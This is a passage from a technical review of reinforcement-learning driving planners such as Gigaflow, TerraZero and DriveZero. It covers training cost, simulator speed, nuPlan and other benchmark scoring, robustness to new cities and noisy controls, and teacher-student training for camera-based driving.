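$$|\hat{A}_t| < 0.01\,\bar{A}_{\max}$$

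where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantage, positive or negative, in each round. The threshold adjusts itself as training progresses, so nobody has to retune it when the scale of the rewards changes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this advantage filtering. It removes about 80% of steps on average and more than 90% early in training.

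Filtering discarded 80% of the data and raised the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second, a factor of 2.3. The gain was less than fivefold because the simulator still has to produce every step before the filter can reject it. If learning time falls in proportion to the data, these speeds imply that learning took about 70% of the training time without the filter and about 30% with it.

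The researchers expected the filter only to speed up training, but it also improved the final policy. Without it, performance levelled off substantially lower on one of the CARLA benchmarks, and up to 5% of trips in Gigaflow's own simulator ran out of time. A plausible reason is that uneventful steps outweigh the rare eventful ones in each unfiltered batch. The filter can only select from what happens in the simulator, so it doesn't help the policy learn to handle hazards that the simulator leaves out.

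TerraZero applies the same idea less strictly. It samples short stretches of driving at random, with a higher probability for those with larger total advantages, and gives the frequently sampled ones less weight to reduce the resulting bias. Wu and colleagues argue that wasting some simulated driving makes sense when generating it takes little computation and wasting it saves computation elsewhere.

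### The bill for one training run

A full Gigaflow run covers a trillion steps and 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes 1,900 GPU-hours, or just under ten days on eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km at public cloud prices, which implies a total of under $8,000, or at most about $4.20 per GPU-hour.

That price largely removes Aradi's objection to the computation needed for training, at least for policies that receive exact positions instead of camera images. Changing the reward or the network still usually means training again from scratch, but each new run now costs only about that much.

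*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the car maker Xiaomi EV, trained a policy called DriveRL, also with PPO, in about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, or roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. This is close to Gigaflow's total, but DriveRL collected only about 52 billion steps, a twentieth as many, partly because only one car per world was learning while recordings or simple rules controlled the others. DriveRL still scored slightly higher than Gigaflow on val14 with reactive traffic (94.25 against 93.8), so the number of steps is a poor measure of what a policy has learned. The higher score may be due to DriveRL's training on nuPlan scenes, which Gigaflow did not use.

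Training can also take much less computation. Feedbagel's *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* summarises a method that adds 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play and finishes training in 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

### Simulating objects instead of images

These prices depend on object-level simulation, which represents a car as a rectangle with a position, heading and speed. The table shows how many agent-steps per second Wu and colleagues report for several object-level simulators. One agent-step advances one road user by one time step.

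| Simulator | One server GPU | Eight server GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | 22,000 | – |
| Waymax | 319,000 | – |
| PufferDrive | 745,000 | – |
| Gigaflow | – | 530,000 (1.2 million with advantage filtering) |
| TerraZero | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |

The comparison needs some caution because Wu and colleagues measured GPUDrive, PufferDrive and their own TerraZero, but took the Waymax and Gigaflow figures from the original papers. For Gigaflow they chose the speed without advantage filtering, even though TerraZero also skips low-value data. Gigaflow trained with filtering, and against that speed TerraZero is 2.3 times as fast, not 5.3 times. Steps also differ in length, covering 0.3 seconds of driving in Gigaflow's training and 0.2 seconds in DriveRL's.

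Simulation speed can depend heavily on the set-up. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani and colleagues, 2025) advertised a million steps a second, about 45 times what Wu and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to heavily batched simulation and their own to a more realistic configuration.

Gigaflow gets its speed by keeping the whole simulation on the GPU, while TerraZero runs the simulation in C on CPUs and reserves the GPU for the neural network. In TerraZero, the simulation and the network read and write the same memory, so the system spends no time copying data between programs. Its speed only slightly more than doubles from one GPU to eight, possibly because the CPUs can't keep up.

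Even the slowest simulator in the table is much faster than one that renders realistic images. Wu and colleagues put CARLA's image rendering at tens of frames per second. At 50 frames per second, one copy of CARLA would need more than 600 years to produce Gigaflow's trillion steps.

The difference comes partly from the amount of data. A Gigaflow observation contains about a thousand numbers, while one colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million. The renderer must also compute which surface is visible at each pixel and how light falls on it. The policy then needs a large vision network to recover the positions of cars and lanes, which the simulator already had in exact form before rendering the image.

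One compromise is to train policies on simplified images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe and colleagues (2026) added a fast, simplified renderer to PufferDrive and found that policies trained on its images kept improving with more self-play. *Argus* (2026) describes a policy trained on simplified camera views for 60 billion steps, which is 6% of Gigaflow's total.

### Costs outside the final run

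The $8,000 pays for one successful run by a team that already knew which settings to use. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran shorter experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. Each took 660 GPU-hours, which would cost up to about $2,800 at the same rate. They tuned the training settings in a simplified simulator by training many policies side by side and copying the settings of the best ones.

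Debugging may have been more expensive. As the policy improved, its driving mistakes became so rare that faults in the simulator caused most of the remaining incidents. For example, gaps in the simulated road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, made the simulator wrongly register that a car had left the road. Such faults become noticeable only once a policy is very good, so the team repeatedly trained a new policy to a high standard, watched videos of its crashes and fixed the code. The researchers don't say how many runs this took. Fifty full runs would have cost up to $400,000 in computing, and the engineers' salaries would probably have cost more.

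Knowing the published method doesn't remove the need for this computation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas using the PufferDrive simulator, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The policies performed worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other drivers to make room. The researchers list scale and reward design among their main remaining problems, which suggests that they would need more and longer training runs.

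The car also has to work out where everything is before it can use a small policy. DriveZero's camera-based planner does this with a standard ViT-L vision network, which has about 300 million parameters. The network splits each image from four cameras into small patches, typically several hundred, and applies nearly all of its parameters to each patch. That takes hundreds of billions of multiplications per frame, compared with several million for Gigaflow's policy. Training the vision network involved processing 1.6 billion images, counting repeats.

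A rule-based planner needs perception too, so reinforcement learning doesn't add this computation. But perception time limits how much a faster planner can reduce the car's total delay. If perception takes 50 milliseconds per frame and a learned policy cuts planning from 10 milliseconds to 1, planning becomes ten times faster, but the total delay falls by only 15%.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning can also be large. Researchers use it to fine-tune vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and output driving actions. *Argus* reports that Alpamayo 1, a vision-language model for driving, has 10.5 billion parameters, about 3,500 times as many as Gigaflow's policy. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 21 GB. If the car's computer can read 250 GB of memory a second, reading them once takes 84 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision at ten decisions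 a second. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the computer has to read the parameters again for almost every word.

### Putting search back in the car

Some teams now deliberately return part of the work to the vehicle. DriveRL can act directly on its policy's first choice, but *DriveZero* also tests a version that searches before acting. The policy proposes up to 64 first actions, counting its preferred one. The planner then simulates five steps, or one second, after each of them. It lets the policy choose the later actions and assumes that the other road users continue their present motion. If no simulation ends early in a crash or another serious fault, the score of an action is

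$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \gamma^{\ell} r_\ell + \gamma^5 V(o_5)$$

where $r_\ell$ is the training reward at step $\ell$ and $V(o_5)$ is the critic's estimate of everything that follows. The car switches to another action only if it beats the policy's first choice by at least 0.03, roughly the reward for three steps of flawless driving. Without this margin, the car might keep changing its mind because of small errors in the simulation or the critic.

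With 64 candidates and five steps, the search needs about 320 extra network evaluations per decision. The candidates run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, which adds delay. The search also puts the reward function and the critic back into the car. Engineers could then check why the planner preferred one action, as they can with PDM-Closed, although most of the score would usually come from the critic, which is itself a neural network.

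With 64 candidates, this extra computation raised the average score over six nuPlan tests only from 93.01 to 93.57. With eight, the gain was 0.11 points. Using 64 candidates added an average of 0.99 points in the three tests where other vehicles replay recorded paths, but only 0.12 in the three with reactive traffic. This may be because the search assumes that other vehicles don't react to the car. A better model of other drivers might help more, but it would also take longer to run.

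*DriveTTO* (2026) takes a similar approach with a planner that proposes whole paths. It searches around the proposals' end points for better ones, and two scoring networks help to decide whether a new path should replace the current plan. DriveZero's camera-based planner does no such search, but it still proposes 64 paths and scores them all before choosing one. This is broadly the same method as PDM-Closed, with neural networks replacing the hand-written candidates and the scoring formula.

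### Small networks trained in other ways

Small networks need little computation to run, however they were trained. The Xiaomi team trained the same camera-based network once on human driving and once on paths from DriveRL, and both versions needed the same amount of computation to run. Engineers can also move a slow planner's work to the cluster without reinforcement learning. For example, they could run an optimiser for several minutes on each of a million simulated scenes and then train a small network to imitate its choices.

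Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the computation needed to run a policy only if it trains a small network to drive well enough without a later search or scoring stage, and imitation learning would not.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce the computation a planner needs in the car. In the val14 results that Wu and colleagues collected for reactive traffic, the imitation-trained planner FlowDrive scored 85.37 on its own. It reached 92.96 only with extra guidance and PDM-Closed's scoring method to choose among its paths. Another imitation-trained planner, G2DP, scored 83.91 alone and 92.92 in a variant with rule-based refinement. TerraZero scored 94.19 with a network of about 3.5 million parameters and no such stage. The imitation planners came close to that score with added steps that run in the car.

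These planners differ in design as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The scoring stage also has an unfair advantage on this benchmark, because PDM-Closed's formula closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to score results. A fairer test would train the same small network once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, give both versions the same observations, and run them in reactive traffic without a scoring stage or other help. If the version trained by imitation drove equally well, reinforcement learning would have no computational advantage in the car.

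## Benchmark performance and robustness to unfamiliar situations

Aradi complained that researchers usually tested an agent in the same simulator they had trained it in, so a good result could mean that the agent had learned to drive or only that it had learned the simulator's quirks. Researchers now compare planners on shared benchmarks, and planners trained with reinforcement learning hold the top scores on several of them. But many of these tests still resemble the planner's training in some way, so it matters which parts of a test were new to the planner.

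### How nuPlan scores a drive

Most comparisons use val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. In the reactive version, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

nuPlan's score weights progress, safe distance, speed and comfort 5:5:4:2, as PDM-Closed's formula does. Multipliers then cut the score, usually to zero, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against traffic or covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. A car that covers only 80% of the human's distance but otherwise drives perfectly scores about 94. Braking too hard lowers the score by 12.5 points, and coming within about a second of a collision lowers it by 31. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the score has no penalty for running a red light.

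The table shows scores on reactive val14. The DriveRL figure comes from *DriveZero* and the others from Wu and colleagues.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan data in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | no training | 92.13 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | recordings | 85.37 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | scenes | 90.60 |
| Gigaflow | reinforcement learning | none | 93.8 |
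| TerraZero | reinforcement learning | maps only | 94.19 |
| DriveRL | reinforcement learning | scenes | 94.25 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beats plain imitation here, but its lead over PDM-Closed is small. The two-point gap between PDM-Closed and TerraZero is equivalent to raising the score from 0 to 100 in about 23 scenarios. The collision counts are more informative. Under nuPlan's rules, PDM-Closed caused a collision in about 23 scenarios, Gigaflow in 18 and TerraZero in 11. With numbers this small, the difference between Gigaflow and TerraZero could easily be due to chance.

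Other papers report a score of 93.12 for CaRL instead of 90.60. The gap matches the 2.5 points that Jaeger and colleagues gained by copying nuPlan's scoring formula into the reward, so the two scores probably belong to different versions of the planner. If so, copying the formula raised CaRL's score by more than the difference between PDM-Closed's and TerraZero's scores.

PDM-Closed does well on val14 even though it can't change lanes, which also suggests that the benchmark is too easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) argues that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough to nearly solve it. A planner can score above 90 without negotiating with other drivers.

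### Why a replayed human drive scores only 82

Wu and colleagues list a score of 82.05 for the recorded human drives in the same reactive test. Every planner in the table scored higher, although the recordings show ordinary driving by competent people.

The low score arises because the human driver's recording is replayed unchanged while the traffic around the car no longer follows the recording. Suppose the human driver sped up after a van had cleared the junction. In the simulation, IDM drives the van, which may reach the junction two seconds later. A real driver would then brake, but the replayed car still speeds up and hits the van. By nuPlan's rules, the replayed car caused a collision in about 14% of scenarios.

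*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human drives score 96.39 when the other vehicles also replay their recordings. A score above 82 in reactive traffic is therefore no evidence that a planner drives better than a person. The replayed version is a better comparison, though it favours the human because everyone else's recorded movements fit the human's path exactly.

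*DriveZero* reports that DriveRL beats the human drives in this version too, by 95.16 to 93.53. But Canevaro and colleagues measured 96.39 for the same human drives, which is higher than DriveRL's score. The two measurements of the human drives differ by more than DriveRL's winning margin, possibly because the two teams made the simulated car follow the recorded path in different ways.

### Gigaflow on unfamiliar benchmarks

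Gigaflow is the best answer so far to Aradi's complaint. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy zero-shot on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the previous best planner on all three, including planners specialised for one benchmark. It scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes.

The benchmarks differed in how much was new to the policy. CARLA's simulator and traffic were new, but the policy had trained on stretched, sheared and mirrored copies of CARLA's maps in Gigaflow. The real streets in nuPlan and Waymax were new to the policy. Scenes in both start from recordings of human traffic, but versions of IDM then drive the other vehicles, so these tests provide little evidence of how the policy copes with human drivers.

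The researchers reviewed every collision in nuPlan and Waymax and judged its cause:

| Cause, as the researchers judged it | nuPlan (1,118 scenarios) | Waymax (44,097 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Road user started or appeared inside the car's outline | 9 | 78 |
| Replayed pedestrian walked into the car | 4 | – |
| Other road user broke a traffic light | 2 | – |
| Unavoidable behaviour by an IDM vehicle | – | 104 |
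| Policy at fault and able to avoid it | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **187** |

The policy's developers also decided which collisions it could have avoided, though they published videos of every one. nuPlan's automatic check classified only 98.4% of scenarios as free of at-fault collisions, so it must have counted most or all of the 15 collisions as the policy's fault, far more than the developers did.

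Excluding the cases where a pedestrian appears inside the car is fair, because no driver could avoid those collisions. The two traffic-light cases are less clear. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that avoids collisions even when other vehicles behave erratically, and a careful human sometimes notices that a car isn't going to stop.

Even a large benchmark contains little driving. The 44,097 scenarios last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so five avoidable collisions amount to roughly one every 20 hours. This isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving, because Waymo's dataset contains many difficult interactions.

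The researchers attribute a third of all infractions in CARLA to gridlock caused by the simulator's own traffic, a fifth to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to unreliable checks at stop signs and red lights. That leaves about 31% for other causes.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports much less success with the same approach. Its two policies scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. They had trained on a map of Tartu, so CARLA's roads were new to them, and they sometimes stopped halfway through tight bends. They also strayed from the route in 45% of scenarios. The larger of the two training runs covered 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

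Some of these failures come from differences between simulators. In about 84% of a sample of 110 red-light violations by one of the policies, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator didn't. In the other 16%, the policy steered into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only its own lane. The policy's collisions with vehicles and pedestrians were about as rare as Gigaflow's.

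Wu and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar maps more directly. They trained five TerraZero policies on different sets of maps and tested each on Waymo's data and four nuPlan cities, scoring safety and realism from 0 to 1. The choice of training maps made almost no difference. Even the policy trained only on five artificial CARLA towns came within 0.02 of the best on average. A policy trained only on American cities did as well in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, as one whose training included Singapore. Each result averages only about 100 scenarios, and the other vehicles in the safety test replayed recordings. Still, new street layouts seem to be a fairly small problem for these policies, as long as the map is accurate.

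### Practising rare situations

Reinforcement learning should help most where human recordings are scarce, and early evidence from Waymo supports this. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, combining imitation with a simple safety reward. They sorted the test scenes by collision risk. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, while adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest ones by more than 38%.

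That policy could practise only in scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded. TerraZero generates its own. For each training episode, the simulator does the following:

1. It loads a real map and ignores the recorded traffic.
2. It places a random number of learning vehicles, sometimes more than any recording contains. Each gets its own size, destination, handling and reward weights, and the simulator hides the destination from 30% of them.
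3. It adds hazards. These include parked vehicles, debris, roadworks that narrow or block a lane, and clusters of crashed cars in four layouts. Pedestrians cross at crossings and also jaywalk.
4. It adds rule-based traffic. Some vehicles use IDM and may switch between cautious and assertive driving partway through, while others run a planner similar to PDM-Closed.
5. It gives each traffic light its own random timing, so lights at the same junction don't coordinate.

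Wu and colleagues tested the resulting policy on InterPlan's rare situations, where the best earlier planner was the rule-based SPDM with 60 candidate paths. The table also includes a planner that Distelzweig and colleagues trained with PPO in ordinary self-play on nuPlan maps.

| Planner | Method | InterPlan | val14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | reinforcement learning | 70.87 | 94.19 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | rules | 63.66 | 91.60 |
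| Ordinary self-play | reinforcement learning | 42.10 | 67.24 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | rules | 42.00 | 92.28 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92.13 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 36.96 | 85.37 |

InterPlan has only 80 scenarios, so TerraZero's seven-point lead over SPDM amounts to about six scenarios. But TerraZero also scored 71.31 on a larger set of 335 scenarios, about ten points above the best imitation planners tested on it. Wu and colleagues used the same network for both benchmarks but changed the reward weights and vehicle settings in its input to suit each one.

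InterPlan wasn't really unfamiliar to TerraZero. The policy had trained on nuPlan's maps, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test situations "resemble scenes the policy already practices". The result shows that a policy can learn to handle roadworks and crashed cars if engineers put them in the simulator, but not what it would do with a hazard that nobody thought of, such as a horse on the road or a mattress falling off a lorry.

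The comparison with ordinary self-play suggests that the generated hazards matter, but the two planners also differ in their rewards, observations and training. A cleaner test would be to remove one kind of hazard, such as roadworks, from TerraZero's training and then measure the score on that kind alone.

TerraZero's main remaining weakness on the 335 scenarios was limited progress, as it covered 67% of the reference distance. Although it had practised such situations, it also caused collisions in roughly 4.5% of the scenarios, compared with 1% in the routine traffic of val14.

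### New cities and disturbed controls

*Shift & Drift*, published in July 2026, tests planners on situations their developers hadn't prepared them for. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings of traffic in Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, Munich, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios. These have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. Drones also record road users who would be hidden from a car, so a planner that leaves the recorded path doesn't encounter empty space where someone was actually standing.

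A second set of tests disturbs the car's controls. At each step, the simulator adds an error to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. In one version, the errors at successive steps are independent. In the other, they drift:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the error at step $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh random number, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The constant $\theta$ sets how quickly the error returns towards zero. It is 2 per second, so a push to one side lasts about half a second. A crosswind or misaligned wheels would have a similar effect.

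Of the five planners tested, only CaRL learned to drive through reinforcement learning. The traffic in these results is replayed from recordings unless the column is labeled otherwise.

| Planner | Method | val14 | New cities | New cities, reactive traffic | val14 with strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 70.27 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 49.95 | 70.45 |
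| PLUTO | imitation with rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 63.03 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 49.39 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 49.44 | 42.69 |

The planners scored within ten points of each other on val14, but their scores were far apart once conditions changed. CaRL led in the new cities mostly because it kept moving. In reactive traffic, it covered 84% of the human's distance, while PDM-Closed covered 53% and often got stuck.

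CaRL wasn't safer, though. It caused collisions in about 11% of the scenarios with replayed traffic, the same as PDM-Closed. In reactive traffic, it caused collisions in 16%, compared with about 10% for PDM-Closed and 11% for PLUTO. Canevaro and colleagues describe CaRL as maintaining both safety and progress, but these figures support only the claim about progress.

The scores in the new cities aren't directly comparable with those on val14, because the researchers relaxed several limits. For example, a car can stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it fails, instead of 0.3. The change was reasonable, because the recorded human drives scored only about 65 under the normal limits and about 90 under the relaxed ones. But the true drop from val14 is therefore larger than the table shows, for CaRL as well as the others.

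*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in CARLA, makes the cause of such a drop easier to identify by pairing each altered route with an ordinary one. If a planner completes the ordinary route but fails the altered one, the alteration is probably responsible. In *Shift & Drift*, by contrast, the streets, the number of pedestrians, the local driving style and the scoring limits all change at once.

The results with disturbed controls favour reinforcement learning more clearly. At the strongest setting, the drifting errors are on average only about half as large as the independent ones, yet they lowered every planner's score further. Independent errors partly cancel out, whereas drifting errors move the car into unfamiliar positions, which is the compounding-error problem that Ross and colleagues described. CaRL lost seven points, while PlanTF lost about half its score and Diffusion Planner slid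 slowly into the oncoming lane, even though the latter two had also been trained on disturbed starting positions.

PPO may help here because it chooses actions at random during training, so the policy has to keep correcting its own small errors. Rowe and colleagues saw the same contrast near the edge of the road, where a self-play policy recovered and one trained by behaviour cloning drifted off. But CaRL also differs from its rivals in its reward and network, and Canevaro and colleagues say nobody has yet separated these causes. Testing a second reinforcement-learned planner, such as Gigaflow or TerraZero, would show whether the advantage comes from reinforcement learning or is specific to CaRL.

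### Traffic that behaves differently

Other drivers' behavior can also be unfamiliar to a policy trained in self-play, because it has mostly trained with copies of itself. If every copy learns that the car on the left gives way, the copies can drive smoothly together but crash into a driver who follows a different convention.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this in BehaviorBench, a benchmark of traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. They picked 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction and ran each planner among several types of traffic. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Their hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed until all 15 of its candidate paths fail, then tries the actions the self-play policy rates most highly.

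| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 59.45 | 45.08 | 37.07 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.23 | 24.11 | 20.68 |
| Hybrid of the two | 73.98 | 57.10 | 52.37 |

The self-play planner did best when the surrounding vehicles were copies of itself. This alone doesn't prove that it had adapted too closely to them, because PDM-Closed also did best in that traffic and was never trained with other vehicles. Self-play vehicles may just be easier to drive among, and replayed vehicles don't react at all.

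The self-play policy almost never caused a crash when it drove among copies of itself. Among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), its collision rate was about ten times as high. That rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training, so more of the same training was not going to fix the problem. Adding comfort and lane-keeping terms to the reward widened the gap between the two settings.

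Gigaflow probably avoids much of the problem by randomising every driver's reward weights, so its copies don't all drive alike. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest this explanation, although they didn't test Gigaflow. Its score of 93.8 on val14 supports the explanation, since it had never trained with IDM traffic. Its figure of more than 3 million km between incidents is weaker evidence, because the only other drivers in that test were copies of itself with cautious settings.

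The same problem can work in a planner's favour on val14, where IDM drives the other cars. CaRL and DriveRL both trained with IDM-style traffic. The Xiaomi team also tried self-play, which barely changed DriveRL's nuPlan scores. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark not rewarding natural interaction with other drivers. The team still chose the self-play version for real vehicles, so it evidently didn't consider the benchmark decisive.

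### Noise and difficult drivers in training

Developers can also make training less predictable. In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add noise to the car's state and movements. In a fifth of episodes, the simulator switches off all the traffic lights. In the other episodes, it removes some lights at random and leaves 5% of the remaining lights permanently green. These traffic-light changes prepare the policy for nuPlan, where the recorded state of a light is often wrong.

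TerraZero has an option for noisy observations, but Wu and colleagues leave it off by default. Its robustness to unfamiliar maps and hazards therefore doesn't imply robustness to bad sensor data.

Gigaflow's simulator also includes agents that make mistakes. Up to 5% of agents occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% occasionally brake sharply for no reason. They drive normally the rest of the time, so other agents can't tell in advance which cars to avoid. The training program discards the faulty agents' own experience because the policy would otherwise learn from actions it didn't choose.

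Random mistakes by road users rarely happen at the worst possible moment. Adversarial training makes such badly timed mistakes more likely by rewarding some road users for making the planner fail. However, a road user can always force a crash by swerving into the car at the last moment, and no policy can learn anything useful from a crash it couldn't avoid. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a teacher policy has to create scenes that are hard for the student policy but still solvable.

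*CounterPlay* (2026) takes a trained self-play policy and trains it further, restarting from a point before each of its past failures. This raised the policy's BehaviorBench scores by nearly 8 points. The method focuses training on the policy's actual weaknesses, but it can find only those that appear in its simulator.

### Do self-play drivers resemble people?

Making the other drivers varied or hostile doesn't make them behave like humans. *SPACeR* (2025) names the gap between self-play policies and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

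The usual test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The simulator receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures how probable the real outcome is, judging by the 32 simulated ones. In the 2024 edition, interaction measures such as distances and collisions make up 45% of the score, position relative to the road 35%, and speed and acceleration 20%.

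In the 2023 edition, real human driving scores 0.722 and vehicles that never move score 0.501. Gigaflow scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632, so they closed about 53% and 59% of the gap between stationary vehicles and human driving. Neither had learned from human driving. However, Gigaflow relied on a simple script to control its pedestrians, and adding a little random noise to every position, to imitate sensor error, raised its score by about 0.02.

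The score doesn't separate human-like traffic from crude traffic very well. When Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 version to their interactive scenes, the real recordings scored 0.80, and IDM, which is only a formula for following the car ahead, scored 0.67. Ordinary self-play was supposed to improve on IDM but scored slightly lower, at 0.64. Self-play with varied reward weights reached 0.68 to 0.69, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic, scored 0.74.

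To make self-play more human, *SPACeR* first trains a model on recorded behaviour to predict how people drive, then rewards the self-play policy for actions to which that model assigns a high probability. Wu and colleagues compare SPACeR with TerraZero on the 2024 challenge. The two are practically tied for vehicles, at 0.741 and 0.740 respectively, but SPACeR leads by 0.729 to 0.688 for pedestrians and cyclists.

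SPACeR and TerraZero tie for vehicles, but their simulated vehicles behave very differently. On average, the closest of SPACeR's 32 simulated versions is 4.1 metres from where the vehicles really went, compared with 6.1 metres for TerraZero. However, SPACeR's vehicles collide in 3.6% of cases and TerraZero's in 0.6%. A planner that trains among SPACeR's drivers rather than TerraZero's would encounter more human-like paths and also more crashes that no human driver would have had.

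## Training on idealised observations and driving with real sensors

Most of the leading planners on these benchmarks receive privileged observations, meaning the exact position, speed and size of every nearby road user and an accurate map. A real car has to estimate all of this from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The estimates are noisy and slightly out of date, and they omit anyone who is hidden from the sensors or whom the software fails to recognise.

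Small position errors matter because a planner also depends on speeds. Suppose the typical position error is 0.3 metres, and the car calculates another vehicle's speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart. The typical speed error is then $0.3\sqrt{2}/0.1 \approx 4.2$ metres per second, or 15 km/h, so a vehicle at a steady speed can appear to brake hard. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but adds delay, and at 50 km/h a car travels almost 3 metres in 0.2 seconds.

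A simulator with realistic images would expose the policy to these problems, but it is too slow for most of the training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train mostly on simple data and still get a policy that works with real sensors.

### Adding perception errors to object-level training

The least demanding approach keeps the object-level simulator and corrupts its output before the policy receives it. The simulator can shift positions, delay updates and delete some road users, much as Gigaflow adds noise and leaves out parts of the map.

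Simulated errors that are independent from one step to the next imitate real ones poorly. If a simulated detector has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, it will miss the same pedestrian for ten frames in a row in about one of every 10 billion ten-frame sequences. A real detector might miss all ten frames whenever someone in dark clothes stands in front of a dark hedge.

A learned error model can reproduce the patterns in a car's perception errors. Engineers run the car's perception software on recorded drives, compare its output with accurate labels, and train a model to predict the errors from factors such as distance, weather and what the software missed a moment earlier. The simulator then draws errors from this model.

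Reusing the recorded errors directly is simpler. The Xiaomi team did this when it prepared DriveRL, its object-level policy, for real cars. *DriveZero* reports that the team combined accurate, automatically labelled scenes with recorded output from the cars' own perception software, and applied extensive domain randomisation. In the car, separate modules for object detection, mapping and navigation supply the policy's input. The policy has driven a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road, though the demonstration video can't show how often it would need a safety driver.

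Perception errors recorded on a real drive are valid only for the path the car took. If a lorry hid a cyclist from the original car, a simulated car three metres to the left might have a clear view of the cyclist, but the recorded output would still leave the cyclist out. An error model can recalculate what is visible from the new position, but it will reproduce rare failures badly if its training data contain few of them.

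nuPlan is no help in judging these methods, because it gives every planner exact positions. Of the Xiaomi team's self-play variants, the one with the highest average nuPlan score had three kinds of disturbance switched off, including gaps in the position history and noise in the vehicle's movements. A team that chose its training settings by nuPlan score would remove the very features that might help on the road.

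### DriveZero: a camera planner that copies a privileged teacher

Teacher-student training avoids the need to simulate perception errors. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher on privileged observations, and a student network with camera input then learns to copy the teacher's driving. Only the teacher, which is small and quick to run, needs billions of practice steps.

The full DriveZero system works as follows:

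1. PPO trains the teacher, DriveRL, in simulations that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. The teacher has 5.7 million parameters. It receives up to 96 road users with their movements over the past 0.8 seconds, the nearby map and traffic lights, and two goal points.
2. A separate vision network learns to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models. This requires only raw images, so nobody has to label cars or lanes.
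3. The team takes about 100,000 recorded moments for which it has both camera images and exact positions. The teacher starts from the positions and drives for four simulated seconds, while everyone else follows the recording.
4. The student receives the camera images from the same moment, its own car's motion and a navigation command. Training moves only the closest of its 64 proposed paths towards the teacher's path. The other proposals remain free to represent different manoeuvres.
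5. A scoring network learns to predict how NAVSIM's formula would rate each proposal. The car follows the one with the highest predicted score.

The teacher's reward subtracts 1 point for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, and adds 0.5 for reaching the goal. A drive with no faults in lane position, speed, comfort or safe distance gets up to 1 more point. Like nuPlan's score, the reward has no penalty for running a red light, so a teacher that runs red lights could still score well and pass the fault on to the student.

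The table compares the planners on three tests. Navtest is NAVSIM's set of 12,146 recorded scenes. Navhard has 244 difficult scenes and 4,164 rendered variations on them. HUGSIM is a closed-loop test. DriveZero-Scale is the same student trained with 237,000 extra simulated scenes from *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025). DrivoR-Scale is an imitation-trained camera planner that also uses extra scenes from *SIMSCALE*.

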